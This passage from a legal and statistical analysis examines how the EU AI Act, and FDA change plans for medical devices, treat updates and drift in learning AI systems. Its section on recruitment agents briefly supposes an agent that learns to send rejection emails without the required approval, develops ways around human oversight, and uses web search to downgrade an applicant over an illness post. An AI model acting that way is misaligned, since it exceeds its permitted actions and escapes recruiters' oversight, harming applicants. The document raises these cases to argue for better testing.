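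By Ferrario's criterion, the retrained system is new because the added constraints and explanations changed its profile, unless the provider determined the changes in advance and the overall grade allows for a drop in accuracy. He also takes the retraining as a sign that the level fell, although he describes accuracy as remaining stable. The changed profile is enough to support his conclusion even if the level did not fall.

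The Act would probably also require a new assessment, but on narrower grounds. If the fairness constraints only reduced a risk, they would not be a substantial modification under the risk-based reading of Article 3(23). The faulty explanations are a better reason for a new assessment, because doctors can't oversee a system properly if its explanations mislead them.

Requiring the level to stay the same is too strict for a system that is meant to improve. A tumour detector that rises from medium to high fails the criterion, just as it would if it dropped to low. Ferrario reduces the problem by using a few broad levels, so that small fluctuations do not matter, and his discussion of reassessment is mostly about declines, but his definition covers changes in both directions. A better requirement for the Act would be that the level does not fall. This is no longer identity in the logical sense,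 since it treats the earlier and later versions differently, but that is acceptable because the Act only needs a test for when the old evidence is no longer good enough.

The overall grade is a more serious problem, because Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one dimension if the others remain high. Suppose the grade is the average of a hiring tool's accuracy and the ratio between women's and men's selection rates. If accuracy rises from 0.88 to 0.96 while the ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.78, the average stays at 0.87. The Act doesn't allow this trade-off, because a system has to meet each requirement separately. An overall grade would fit the Act only if every dimension also had a minimum score.

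Ferrario's point about copies is more useful for monitoring. The Act has no rule for deciding when two copies count as the same system. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, and if each copy learns from local patients, good results at one are weak evidence about the other eleven. A provider that finds a fault in one copy has to work out whether the others share it. The provider can combine monitoring data from several customers only while their copies remain alike.

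### What users cannot know about an updated system

People who work with a system every day learn when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which even expert users cannot explain why a new version gives a different output for the same input. The provider may not have recorded the relevant information, or may have put it in technical documents that a doctor can't obtain or has no time to read. A doctor who does read them may still not learn what to do differently.

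Their main example is a system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient locally, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months of use, a firmware upgrade changes the images from the hospitals' scanners, and the provider retrains the model on newer cases. Overall performance improves slightly and stays within the assessed limits. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and many borderline cases get a different recommendation than before.

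Four days after the update, a doctor who does not know about it follows the system's recommendation to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system was within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system. Neither can show that the doctor knew about the change, and an investigator would have the same difficulty because compliance records don't establish what the person overseeing the system understood.

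Ferrario and Hatherley do not want providers to announce every update, since staff would soon ignore the messages. They propose disclosure when

$$\Delta\big(m(t_0), m(t_i)\big) > \varepsilon,$$

where $m(t_0)$ contains the system's measured results at deployment, $m(t_i)$ contains those after update $i$, $\Delta$ is the distance between them and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold chosen for the setting. For the stroke system, a short message on the screen would give the date of the update and warn that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. A doctor could open a summary of what changed, and auditors would get the full test results. The hospital would confirm that it had received the information.

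This would be a valuable addition to the Act, which has no comparable rule for updates within the assessed limits. But the rule can miss the stroke update if $m$ contains only overall accuracy and calibration, because those hardly changed. The provider also has to measure how often each recommendation occurs in different patient groups.

Comparing updates only with the original version can also miss large changes for users. Suppose the fifth update has taken the system far from the original version, doctors have got used to it, and the provider then restores the original. The distance from the baseline is zero, so the rule requires no message, although the doctors face the largest change so far. The provider should therefore also compare each update with the version its users know. The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test whether such messages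 improve decisions.

### Conformity as a failure rate with an expiry date

Monitoring is easier to evaluate if the original assessment states exactly what should remain true. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, would express conformity as a failure rate that holds for a specified mix of cases, with a given confidence and for a limited period. If $q_c$ is the share of cases of type $c$ and $p_c$ is the probability that the system fails on them, the overall failure rate is

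$$\bar{p}(q) = \sum_c q_c\,p_c.$$

| Quantity | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| $a$ | The exact configuration, including model version, prompts, tools and memory |
| $\hat{q}$ | The mix of cases that the deployer declares |
| $\tau$ | The limit below which the failure rate must stay |
| $\alpha$ | The accepted risk of approving a system whose failure rate is not below the limit |
| $\beta$ | The accepted risk of a false alarm during monitoring |
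| $H$ | The number of cases after which the approval expires |
| $\pi_f$ | The fallback, such as a human decision, if the approval lapses |

With a limit of 5%, an $\alpha$ of 2.5% and an audit of 400 cases, the system may fail at most 11 times, a measured rate of 2.75%. The gap between 2.75% and 5% allows for the possibility that the sample had a lower failure rate than the system's true rate by chance.

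Specifying the mix of cases helps with systems that do not change themselves. Suppose a hiring tool fails on 3% of applications for cashier jobs and 11% of those for management jobs. If 90% of applications are for cashier jobs, its failure rate is 3.8%. If the retailer later advertises more management posts and the share of cashier applications falls to 60%, the rate rises to 6.2% and exceeds the limit, although the tool is the same. (A deployer could cheat by declaring an easy mix, so deVadoss proposes a financial penalty based on the cases that actually arrive.)

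The Act requires providers to declare levels of accuracy, but not how confident they are in those levels. deVadoss also criticises it for not limiting how long conformity lasts. That criticism is right for systems that providers assess themselves, but certificates from notified bodies expire under Article 44 after at most four years for Annex III uses and five for Annex I products. Four years is still a long time for a system that retrains every month, and an expiry after a set number of cases or updates would make more sense.

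The proposal fits learning systems badly in one respect, because deVadoss would treat any change to the configuration as a substantial modification. A credit model that updates its weights daily would then need a new audit every day. This standard goes well beyond Article 3(23) and would make the exemption for pre-determined changes useless. It would be more workable to approve the update procedure and require every new model to pass the audit before use.

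But repeated audits give bad versions more chances to pass. deVadoss simulated 24 successive approvals, or two years of monthly updates. On average, 70% of the versions were good, and the rest had a failure rate exactly at the limit.

| Method | Runs in which at least one bad version passed | Good versions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same test each time | 23% | 94% |
| Halve the accepted risk of error each time | 1% | 21% |
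| "Alpha-investing", which adjusts the accepted risk to earlier results | 34% | 92% |

Halving the accepted risk is safe, but it soon blocks nearly every update. Alpha-investing did slightly worse here than simply repeating the test, but it has the advantage of a mathematical guarantee that limits bad approvals relative to all approvals. These results come from a preprint that uses only synthetic data, but they show why a provider's plan should state how many wrong approvals the provider expects over several years, as well as the error rate of one test.

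### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a hiring tool's accuracy for one group of applicants falls from $p_0 = 90\%$ to $p_1 = 87\%$. The provider uses a test with 5% two-sided significance, so it raises a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. It also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of labelled cases it needs from the group is approximately

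$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.588+0.282}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 840.$$

This assumes the provider knows the original 90% accuracy exactly. If it has to estimate that figure from a sample too, it needs about 1,770 cases from each period.

If the tool handles 2,000 applications a month and recruiters label a quarter of them, the provider gets 500 labelled cases a month.

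| Group's share of applicants | Labelled cases per month | Time to reach 840 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | About 3 months |
| 10% | 50 | About 17 months |
| 2% | 10 | 7 years |
| 1% | 5 | 14 years |

Larger declines show up much sooner. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 85 cases to detect, and even the group that makes up 2% of applicants reaches that number in less than nine months. deVadoss's simulated monitor was also better at detecting large changes. When the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the alarm came after an average of 55 cases. When it rose only to 8%, more than half of the simulated runs ended without an alarm, although each continued for 1,000 cases after the rise.

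An audit of all cases together can miss failures in a small group. In another of deVadoss's simulations, 1% of the cases came from a group for which the system failed 15% of the time, three times the limit. An audit of 400 cases still had an 85% chance of approving the system. Showing that the system was acceptable for this group would have required 312 cases from the group, or about 31,200 cases in an ordinary random sample.

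Monthly updates make the waiting times in the table a bigger problem. After seven years, the 840 cases from the group that makes up 2% of applicants would come from 84 different versions of the system, so the result would not describe any particular version. Testing more often raises the risk of false alarms. A provider that runs a separate test at the 5% significance level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system never changes.

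A better method is to run each new version on a stored, held-out set of labelled cases, as the vendor in the CV-ranking example does. This comparison needs fewer cases because both versions are tested on the same ones. If the new version introduces errors in 4% of the cases and corrects errors in 1%, about 430 cases are enough to detect the three-point fall. The provider can also collect extra cases from small groups. But stored cases become outdated, so this method detects changes in the system better than changes in the applicants, and the provider still needs some recent cases to detect the latter.

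The provider does not know who belongs to certain groups. Data on ethnicity and health fall into the "special categories" of personal data, which companies may normally not process. The new Article 4a, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers may now do so too because, according to the preamble to the European Union's regulation, their actions can also cause bias.

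Article 4a also prohibits passing these data on to other parties, so twenty employers could not send their applicants' health data to the vendor. Each could perhaps send totals, such as 35 correct results out of 40, if nobody could identify a person from them. The health data must be deleted once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, which makes it difficult to build a sample over many years.

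### Twelve small updates

As with the CV-ranking system, small changes can add up if the provider compares each version only with the one before, and they can hide a large decline for one group. Suppose the provider allows no group's accuracy to fall by more than one percentage point per update. Each monthly update lowers accuracy by 0.5 points for one group that makes up a tenth of applicants and raises it by 0.1 points for everyone else. All twelve updates in a year would pass, although the smaller group's accuracy would have fallen by six points.

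| Updates so far | Accuracy for the small group | Accuracy for everyone else | Overall accuracy | Cases from the small group needed to detect its total decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | |
| 1 | 89.5% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 28,600 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 1,850 |
| 8 | 86.0% | 90.8% | 90.3% | 480 |
| 12 | 84.0% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 220 |

After a year, accuracy for the small group has fallen six points, while overall accuracy has risen. The provider could hardly have detected the decline from any single update, because that would have taken about 28,600 cases from the group. Detecting the total decline takes only about 220, so comparing the current version with the assessed one requires far fewer cases than studying each update closely.

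This supports Schnurr's proposal of a periodic review of accumulated updates. He offers it as a safeguard in case lenient treatment of individual updates undermines the rules, and says the Commission should weigh it against the extra burden.

Most of that burden seems modest. Running the current version on stored cases takes little work once the cases are labelled. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to label an application, 220 cases take about 37 hours, and the 840 cases needed to detect a three-point fall without a paired comparison take 140 hours. Labelling 840 cases for each of five groups would occupy one person for about four months. A vendor with hundreds of customers can afford this, but a start-up might not be able to, and it could reasonably begin with the 220-case check. Article 72 already obliges providers to evaluate whether their systems still comply, so much of this work is not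 an additional duty.

A yearly review would still be unreliable for very small groups. The group that makes up 2% of applicants supplies only 120 labelled cases a year, so the provider would miss a six-point fall about four times in ten. Unless it labelled more of this group's applications, it could reliably detect only larger declines.

A fixed interval also suits some systems better than others, since one credit model may change more in a week than another does in a year. It would be better to require a review whenever the system's results differ from the baseline by more than a set amount, and at least once a year. Schnurr does not specify an interval or say who should carry out the review. For most Annex III uses, the reviewer would presumably be the provider, which has an interest in finding that nothing substantial has changed. The provider should at least have to keep the dated results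 and the assessed version, so that an authority can repeat the comparison.

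## What medical devices approved with planned changes show

Medical devices provide the best practical evidence on whether a company can specify changes to an AI system in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some devices together with a "predetermined change control plan". This arrangement resembles the AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes, but manufacturers can use it for any AI device they intend to modify, including one that never learns by itself.

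### What the FDA asks for

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to change a device without a new marketing submission (the application for permission to sell it) if the change follows a plan the FDA has authorised. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. It is not binding. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, a plan has three parts. They are the same three that the FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance explains in detail:

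- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the device should have after each one. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software installs them automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. It links every planned change to a test with a pass mark chosen in advance.
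- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Retraining on new data of the same kind is a typical example. A plan can also cover adding new sources of the same input, such as another make of scanner, or improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

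A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA also expects to reject most changes to the "indications", meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, because it would struggle to judge their safety in advance.

Three of the FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes a manufacturer may make under an approved plan. In the first, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer may retrain the software to find more misplaced tubes and make it work with additional X-ray machines, because the plan includes both changes. The manufacturer may not make it detect collapsed lungs in the same images, even if the new function is as accurate as the old one.

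The second example is more relevant to systems that learn. A manufacturer retrains a patient monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The new version is no better at this, but it can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer didn't plan that ability and needs a new submission before advertising it.

In the third, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so this update also needs a new submission.

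The patient monitor's plan also guards against the accumulation of small declines. Each new version must stay within a fixed margin of the sensitivity of the original device, not of the previous update. (Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a device detects.)

The main difference from the AI Act is that the FDA reviews every plan before it takes effect. It also generally expects a new submission when a manufacturer wants to amend its plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can have the device seized. Under the AI Act, an outside assessor will often review medical devices too, but not hiring tools.

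### A permitted and an excluded update to a CT scan reader

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) begins with software that looks for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs, on CT scans. Such a model may work well at first and then get worse as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. The paper treats retraining on newer scans as an acceptable planned change under both the American and the European rules, but not changes that alter the intended use or add new risks.

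The manufacturer would therefore be allowed to retrain the embolism detector on scans from a new machine if it had described the procedure and the tests beforehand. It would not be allowed to train the detector to find lung tumours on the same scans, even if that took no more engineering, because a missed tumour is a different hazard from a missed clot and nobody assessed the device for it.

Even after a permitted update, a model trained only on new scans may lose what it learned from the old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, the developer can store some old scans and mix them into later training, a method called "rehearsal" that González and colleagues describe as successful. But privacy law may require the developer to delete the old scans.

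The following figures are invented. They give the share of clots the software finds before and after an update.

| Scanner | Share of patients with a clot | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 92% | 88% |
| New model | 40% | 80% | 93% |
| All | 100% | 87% | 90% |

The update helps on average but harms patients whose hospital still has the old scanner. The manufacturer could release it under a plan that requires only a better overall result, but not under one that allows no decline on any scanner. According to González and colleagues, the manufacturer should settle such trade-offs before approval, because neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance defines the metrics or the thresholds. A regulator can therefore approve a well-documented plan even though no common standard exists for how good an update must be.

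The list of acceptable changes also includes "slight adaptations" of the intended use, such as adding a new subpopulation. That is too broad if the device was never meant for those patients. The FDA accepts planned changes that improve performance for a subgroup within the authorised population, but requires a new submission to add patients outside it.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers of AI medical devices use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

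*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a much higher rate, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, only 15 of the roughly 626 other devices would have had a plan, or 2.4%, even though that group includes devices from most of the first year after the final guidance. The studies probably used different sources or definitions, but by either count, most new AI devices do not have a plan.

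Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Uptake may also be low because many manufacturers rarely update their models, and a company that does not intend to retrain its model has little use for a plan. González and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices reported an update with new data.

It is hard to tell what changes the 43 plans allow. About 90% of them have a public list of modifications, and 72% publicly report all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for (the three parts of a plan and a way of notifying users), but there seems to be no published count by type of change. In the 2024 sample, 15 of the 28 plans were for radiology devices, so a large share of the planned changes are probably to image-reading software.

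There also seems to be no published count of plans that allow a device to learn automatically in use, though the number is probably very small. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that AI devices on the market are generally "locked" after authorisation, meaning they stay the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far such updates can go.

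This limits what the American experience can show about the AI Act. The exemption in Article 43(4) is for systems that continue to learn. The devices approved with planned changes mostly seem to receive separate versions that engineers have tested, so it is less clear that the exemption would cover them.

An authorised plan is also only a prediction that future updates will be safe. The counts do not show how many manufacturers have used their plans or how the updated devices performed. A lack of reported accidents would not show that the updates were safe either, because, as Afdideh and colleagues point out, a gradual decline in accuracy does not count as a reportable event in the FDA's database.

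### What a planned update looks like

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has received an update under its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the developers retrained the locked model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears). It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, for subgroups of patients.

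The plan fixed both the procedure and the acceptable results, which is close to what Article 43(4) seems to require. However, the subgroup test compares each new version with the previous one, so it could miss a gradual decline over several updates that a comparison with the original would reveal.

AEGIS, software built by Afdideh and colleagues, automates the decision whether to release a retrained model. They tested it with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and retrained the model ten times. The original version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. The seventh retraining reduced this to 70.2%, which was above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original, and the permitted drop was 1.5 points. AEGIS therefore referred the new version to clinicians, which it would not have done with the fixed minimum alone.

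The experiment also shows how much depends on the chosen limits. AEGIS approved the ninth retraining, which had raised sensitivity to 82.4% but reduced specificity from 93.3% to 85.6%. Among 1,000 patients without sepsis, the original would wrongly flag 67 and the new version 144. Some hospitals would accept twice as many false alarms in return for finding more sepsis, but others would not. The minimum specificity was only 60%, so the software had no reason to ask. (Afdideh and colleagues stress that their thresholds are illustrative and that the study is not a clinical evaluation.)

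### Why medical images are a favourable case

Radiology accounts for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Changes to software that reads scans are unusually easy to plan because the software has one narrow task and experts can often establish the right answer, for example whether a scan shows a clot. The manufacturer can store those scans and test every later version on them.

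Even then, accuracy on scans doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients, so a planned update can meet every target without anyone knowing whether patients are better off. A study by Abulibdeh and colleagues, as summarised by epocrates, found that only 3 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested for patient outcomes.

Most uses in Annex III lack even the reference standard that radiology has. The vendor of a hiring tool can test how often the tool agrees with a panel of recruiters, but a higher score might only mean that the tool reproduces the panel's prejudices. In the FDA's ventilator example, a different reference standard was enough to put an otherwise covered update outside the plan. A vendor whose panel changes every year would face the same problem with every update.

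The FDA's approach fits open-ended software even less well. It depends on a short list of changes and a test for each, which works for an embolism detector because its possible errors are missed clots and false alarms. An assistant that handles any request a user types has no comparable list of errors. Experience with devices supports planning for narrow updates released as separate versions, but it provides almost no evidence that a company can plan updates to software whose behaviour it cannot list.

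### Where Europe stands

European device law has no equivalent of the American plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Medical Device Regulation has no direct counterpart to "substantial modification" and deals with changes mainly through notified bodies and the manufacturer's quality management system. Manufacturers have to comply with both laws, so an update can be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act and still need a notified body's attention under device law.

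In 2025, the AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national device authorities work together, published joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on how the two laws interact. It does not seem to have closed this gap. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues mentioned that the two bodies had begun to issue joint guidance, but they found no EU instrument that establishes a pathway like the American one. The AI Act also does not specify how precisely a manufacturer must describe its planned changes.

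The gap matters more if reassessment is slow. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 survey in which only 7 of 35 notified bodies offered an audit within a year. A manufacturer that must wait that long may leave an outdated model in use.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU regulation amending the AI Act, left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, so the high-risk requirements will still apply to them directly. It also tries to prevent a shortage of assessors by allowing notified bodies for medical devices, under certain conditions, to assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026 before they have a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to devices. Bodies that have not obtained the new designation by then could be unable to assess these systems when manufacturers need them most.

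### When a planned update changes other systems

American and European plans have the same blind spot, which is that they assess one device at a time. The hospital in Schnurr's example of the risk estimator and the ward monitor uses four systems from different vendors, and the first influences all the others:

1. A risk estimator predicts each patient's chance of death or a major complication within 30 days of surgery.
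2. An anaesthesia adviser suggests more cautious doses for patients with high risk scores.
3. A ward monitor watches patients after surgery and raises the alarm sooner for those with high scores.
4. A bed planner uses the monitor's predictions to help allocate intensive-care beds and decide when patients can go home.

The planned recalibration makes the estimator's predictions for elderly patients more accurate, while the other three systems stay the same.

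A better estimator can make the ward monitor worse. Suppose the old estimator exaggerated the risk for elderly patients, giving a score of 20% to someone with a true risk of 14%. The monitor uses sensitive alarm settings for scores of at least 20%, and its provider tested it with the old scores. After an update corrects the estimates, elderly patients with a true risk between 14% and 20% score below the cut-off and get the less sensitive settings.

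If the hospital treats 100 such patients a year, about 17 will deteriorate. The monitor detects 95% of these cases with the sensitive settings, missing about one, and 80% with the other settings, missing three or four. The same patients may also receive less cautious doses of anaesthetic, and the bed planner may send them to an ordinary ward, so the errors could add up for one group.

The estimator's own tests would not reveal any of this, because they compare its scores with patient outcomes, and the update improves that match. González and colleagues recommend being transparent with the manufacturers of all connected systems, which would at least let the monitor's provider know to check its cut-off.

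As a simple test before release, the estimator's provider could run both versions on the same patients and count how many cross the 20% line. The provider would need to know that another system uses that line, so the hospital would have to tell it. Post-market monitoring would come too late to prevent the problem, because the new scores would already be setting the alarms.

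## How the rules apply to AI agents that adapt in use

The AI Act does not define AI agents, so they fall under the same rules as other AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis written for providers, describes five traits that set agents apart: they break a goal into steps, use outside software, complete intermediate steps without asking for approval, change things outside themselves (for example by sending an email) and adjust their plans to the results.

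One of their examples is a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks candidates, conducts first interviews by chat, books further interviews and drafts rejection emails. In the invented examples below, a vendor sells such an agent to a retailer.

### How an agent comes under the high-risk rules

An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, even if a recruiter approves every shortlist. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and this oversight does not by itself exempt a system from that classification. At most, human involvement can help to show that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which Article 6(3) may exempt.

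A vendor might try to use that exemption by splitting the agent into a CV reader, a scoring tool and an interview scheduler. Under the draft, this would not work if the parts together materially influence a decision about a person, because the Commission would classify them as one system. The Commission explicitly extends this principle to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The CV reader would then be part of a high-risk system, because anything it misreads affects the score.

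A part can still be exempt if it is separable and its outputs do not materially influence individual cases. A scheduler that books interviews with people a recruiter has already chosen probably qualifies. If there are too few appointments for everyone and the scheduler offers them in the order of the agent's ranking, it helps decide who gets an interview and probably does not qualify.

The whole-system approach would also be useful when an agent changes. If the CV reader and the scoring tool are one system, the vendor can't replace the CV reader and claim that the high-risk part is unchanged. However, the draft applies the approach only to classification. It also leaves open who the provider is if the retailer connects agents from two vendors. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

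General office agents could be high-risk from the start. The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Terms of service that forbid hiring decisions would not be enough if the sales material shows the agent comparing job candidates.

It is not yet known whether the final guidelines will keep these positions. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not adopted the guidelines. They will not be binding even if adopted.

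### Three kinds of change in a recruitment agent

Nannini and colleagues distinguish anticipated adaptation, continuous learning after deployment and emergent drift.

Anticipated adaptation includes choosing tools from a documented list, learning within a session and retrieving documents. For example, a recruiter tells the agent that a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, and the agent checks the applicant database for licences until the session ends. Its weights, stored memory and tools are unchanged afterwards, so there is nothing to reassess. Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion because they do not count behaviour as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.

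Those conditions are hard to meet for an agent. With twelve tools, there are $12^6$, or about three million, possible sequences of six tool calls. The vendor can test only a tiny fraction of them, so it is more realistic to restrict what each tool can do and test the combinations that could cause harm. Retrieval needs limits too. If the retailer adds staff appraisals to a document store meant for job descriptions, the agent will work with a kind of data that the vendor never tested and can hardly claim to have anticipated.

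Continuous learning means the model's weights change after deployment. Suppose the vendor's software fine-tunes the agent every month on recruiters' corrections. According to Nannini and colleagues, such updates may be substantial modifications if the initial assessment did not foresee and test them. Because this agent continues to learn, the exemption in Article 43(4) is available if the vendor determined the changes and their effect on performance in advance.

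The vendor needs broader tests for an agent than for a ranking tool. If recruiters often give the agent low ratings for being slow, it may learn to send rejection emails without waiting for approval. Its rankings could stay accurate, so a test on stored CVs would not detect the problem. The vendor would also have to run each new version with a simulated mailbox and calendar and check what it does.

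Many vendors do not control the weights, because they build on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on compliance questions for this kind of recruitment system. It reports that the provider can struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier, both before and after release.

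In emergent drift, an agent changes in ways the provider did not anticipate. It may build up memory that gradually changes its behaviour, find new ways to combine its tools, start operating outside its documented uses or develop ways around human oversight. The outcome of the legal tests depends on the kind of drift.

**Memory.** After each vacancy, the agent saves notes about the candidates the recruiters preferred. Over six months it collects many notes about people with long commutes who dropped out, and it begins to rank candidates with long commutes lower. If many of these candidates live in districts with large immigrant populations, this creates a risk of indirect discrimination. The memory is part of the system, the change happened after sale, and the vendor foresaw the notes but not this effect. If the effect is more than trivial, the change is probably a substantial modification.

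The agent has a web search tool for checking whether the employers on a CV exist. One day it searches for an applicant's name, finds a post about an illness and lowers the applicant's rank. Its weights, memory and tools have not changed, so it could have done the same on the day it was sold. Since it is hard to identify any change to the system, the better explanation is that the initial assessment missed a risk. The vendor has to correct this under Article 20 whether or not anyone modified the agent.

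**Wider scope.** A store manager asks the agent who could become a team leader, and the agent uses staff records to rank the employees. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use from recruitment, but the agent's intended purpose doesn't change, because the provider specifies it. The request probably doesn't affect compliance either, because the Act applies the high-risk requirements in light of the intended purpose. On a literal reading, a serious expansion of what the agent does may therefore not be a substantial modification.

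That result is less alarming than it sounds, because Article 9 requires providers to address reasonably foreseeable misuse. A vendor that gives a recruitment agent access to staff records should expect someone to ask it about promotions. The vendor could remove the access or make the agent refuse such requests. The retailer has still used the agent outside its instructions.

### Whether gradual drift can be a change

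EU product law developed around identifiable events. A manufacturer releases new firmware on a particular day, and an engineer can compare the product before and after. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Blue Guide's test for software changes was designed for such updates and does not fit an agent that adapts continuously. They identify three difficulties:

- The modification is a process with no clear date.
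- The agent may already have left the range of behaviour that the risk assessment covered.
- It is unclear whether anyone has made the product available again when the same installation starts to behave differently.

They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

Article 3(23) does not require the product to be made available again, so that problem does not arise. The missing date is more serious, because the date is needed to establish when the retailer's agent stopped being the one the vendor assessed and which applicants the change affected.

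A gradual shift may still count as a change. Article 43(4) exempts certain changes in systems that continue to learn, and this exemption would be largely pointless if the gradual results of learning could never amount to a substantial modification. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) also does not require a change to be sudden.

Deciding when the change becomes substantial is harder. Suppose the agent has saved 400 notes, none of which has much effect alone. As with a series of small updates, the agent has to be compared with the version that was assessed, and the modification becomes substantial once the accumulated notes create a risk beyond what the vendor assessed. It may be impossible to name the exact day this happened, but an authority investigating a rejection in June would only have to show that it had happened by then.

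On the stricter view of foresight, drift within broad limits counts as "foreseen" only if the vendor examined whether the agent would still comply. Announcing that the agent "will adapt to each customer's preferences" is not enough. Before sale, the vendor could simulate a year of use with 50 invented customers, including one whose recruiters consistently mark down older applicants. It could let the agent build up a memory from their feedback, then test its rankings and actions. If the agent stays within its limits for all 50, the vendor has a good argument that it foresaw this kind of drift.

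The plan for an agent should set limits on performance and also specify what the agent may store in memory, which decisions that memory may influence and which actions always need approval.

Under the classification by Nannini and colleagues, the same memory feature can be anticipated adaptation in one vendor's agent and emergent drift in another's, depending on how thoroughly each vendor assessed it. This gives vendors a reason to investigate drift before sale, because they can't later claim to have foreseen drift they didn't look for.

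### Turning drift into versions

To address the missing date, Nannini and colleagues also propose that the provider save versions of the agent's "runtime state" at defined intervals. This state includes the tools the agent can use, its stored memory and its policies, meaning the rules on what it may do. The provider would also compare the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline, set thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a detected change is a substantial modification.

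For the recruitment agent, the saved state could look like this. (The model is included because a new model can change everything else.)

| Part of the agent | What the vendor saves | Example of an event to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version and settings | The supplier releases a new version |
| Tools | Each tool and its permissions | Web search gains access to social media |
| Memory | The notes currently in use | A week's new notes come into use |
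| Policies | The rules on approval | Rejection emails no longer need approval |

A provider can turn the continuous process in the memory row into separate events. The vendor could hold back new notes, test the agent with them once a week and put them into use only if it passes. A recruiter's correction would still apply during the current session, but it would affect later sessions only after the agent passed the test. Each modification would then have a date and distinct versions of the agent before and after it.

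Versions also help to separate drift from chance, since an agent may answer the same question differently even when nothing about it has changed. Suppose the vendor stores 100 applications from people with long commutes. The assessed agent shortlists 30 of them on average, but the number in a single run usually varies randomly between 24 and 36. After six months, one run gives 25, which could be drift or an ordinary low result.

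If the vendor has saved both versions, it can run each of them 20 times. With a standard deviation of 3 per run, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.95.$$

If the averages are 30 and 25, they differ by more than five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Without the old version, the vendor can only compare its past results with current results for different applicants, and it cannot easily tell whether the agent, the applicants or chance caused a change in the results.

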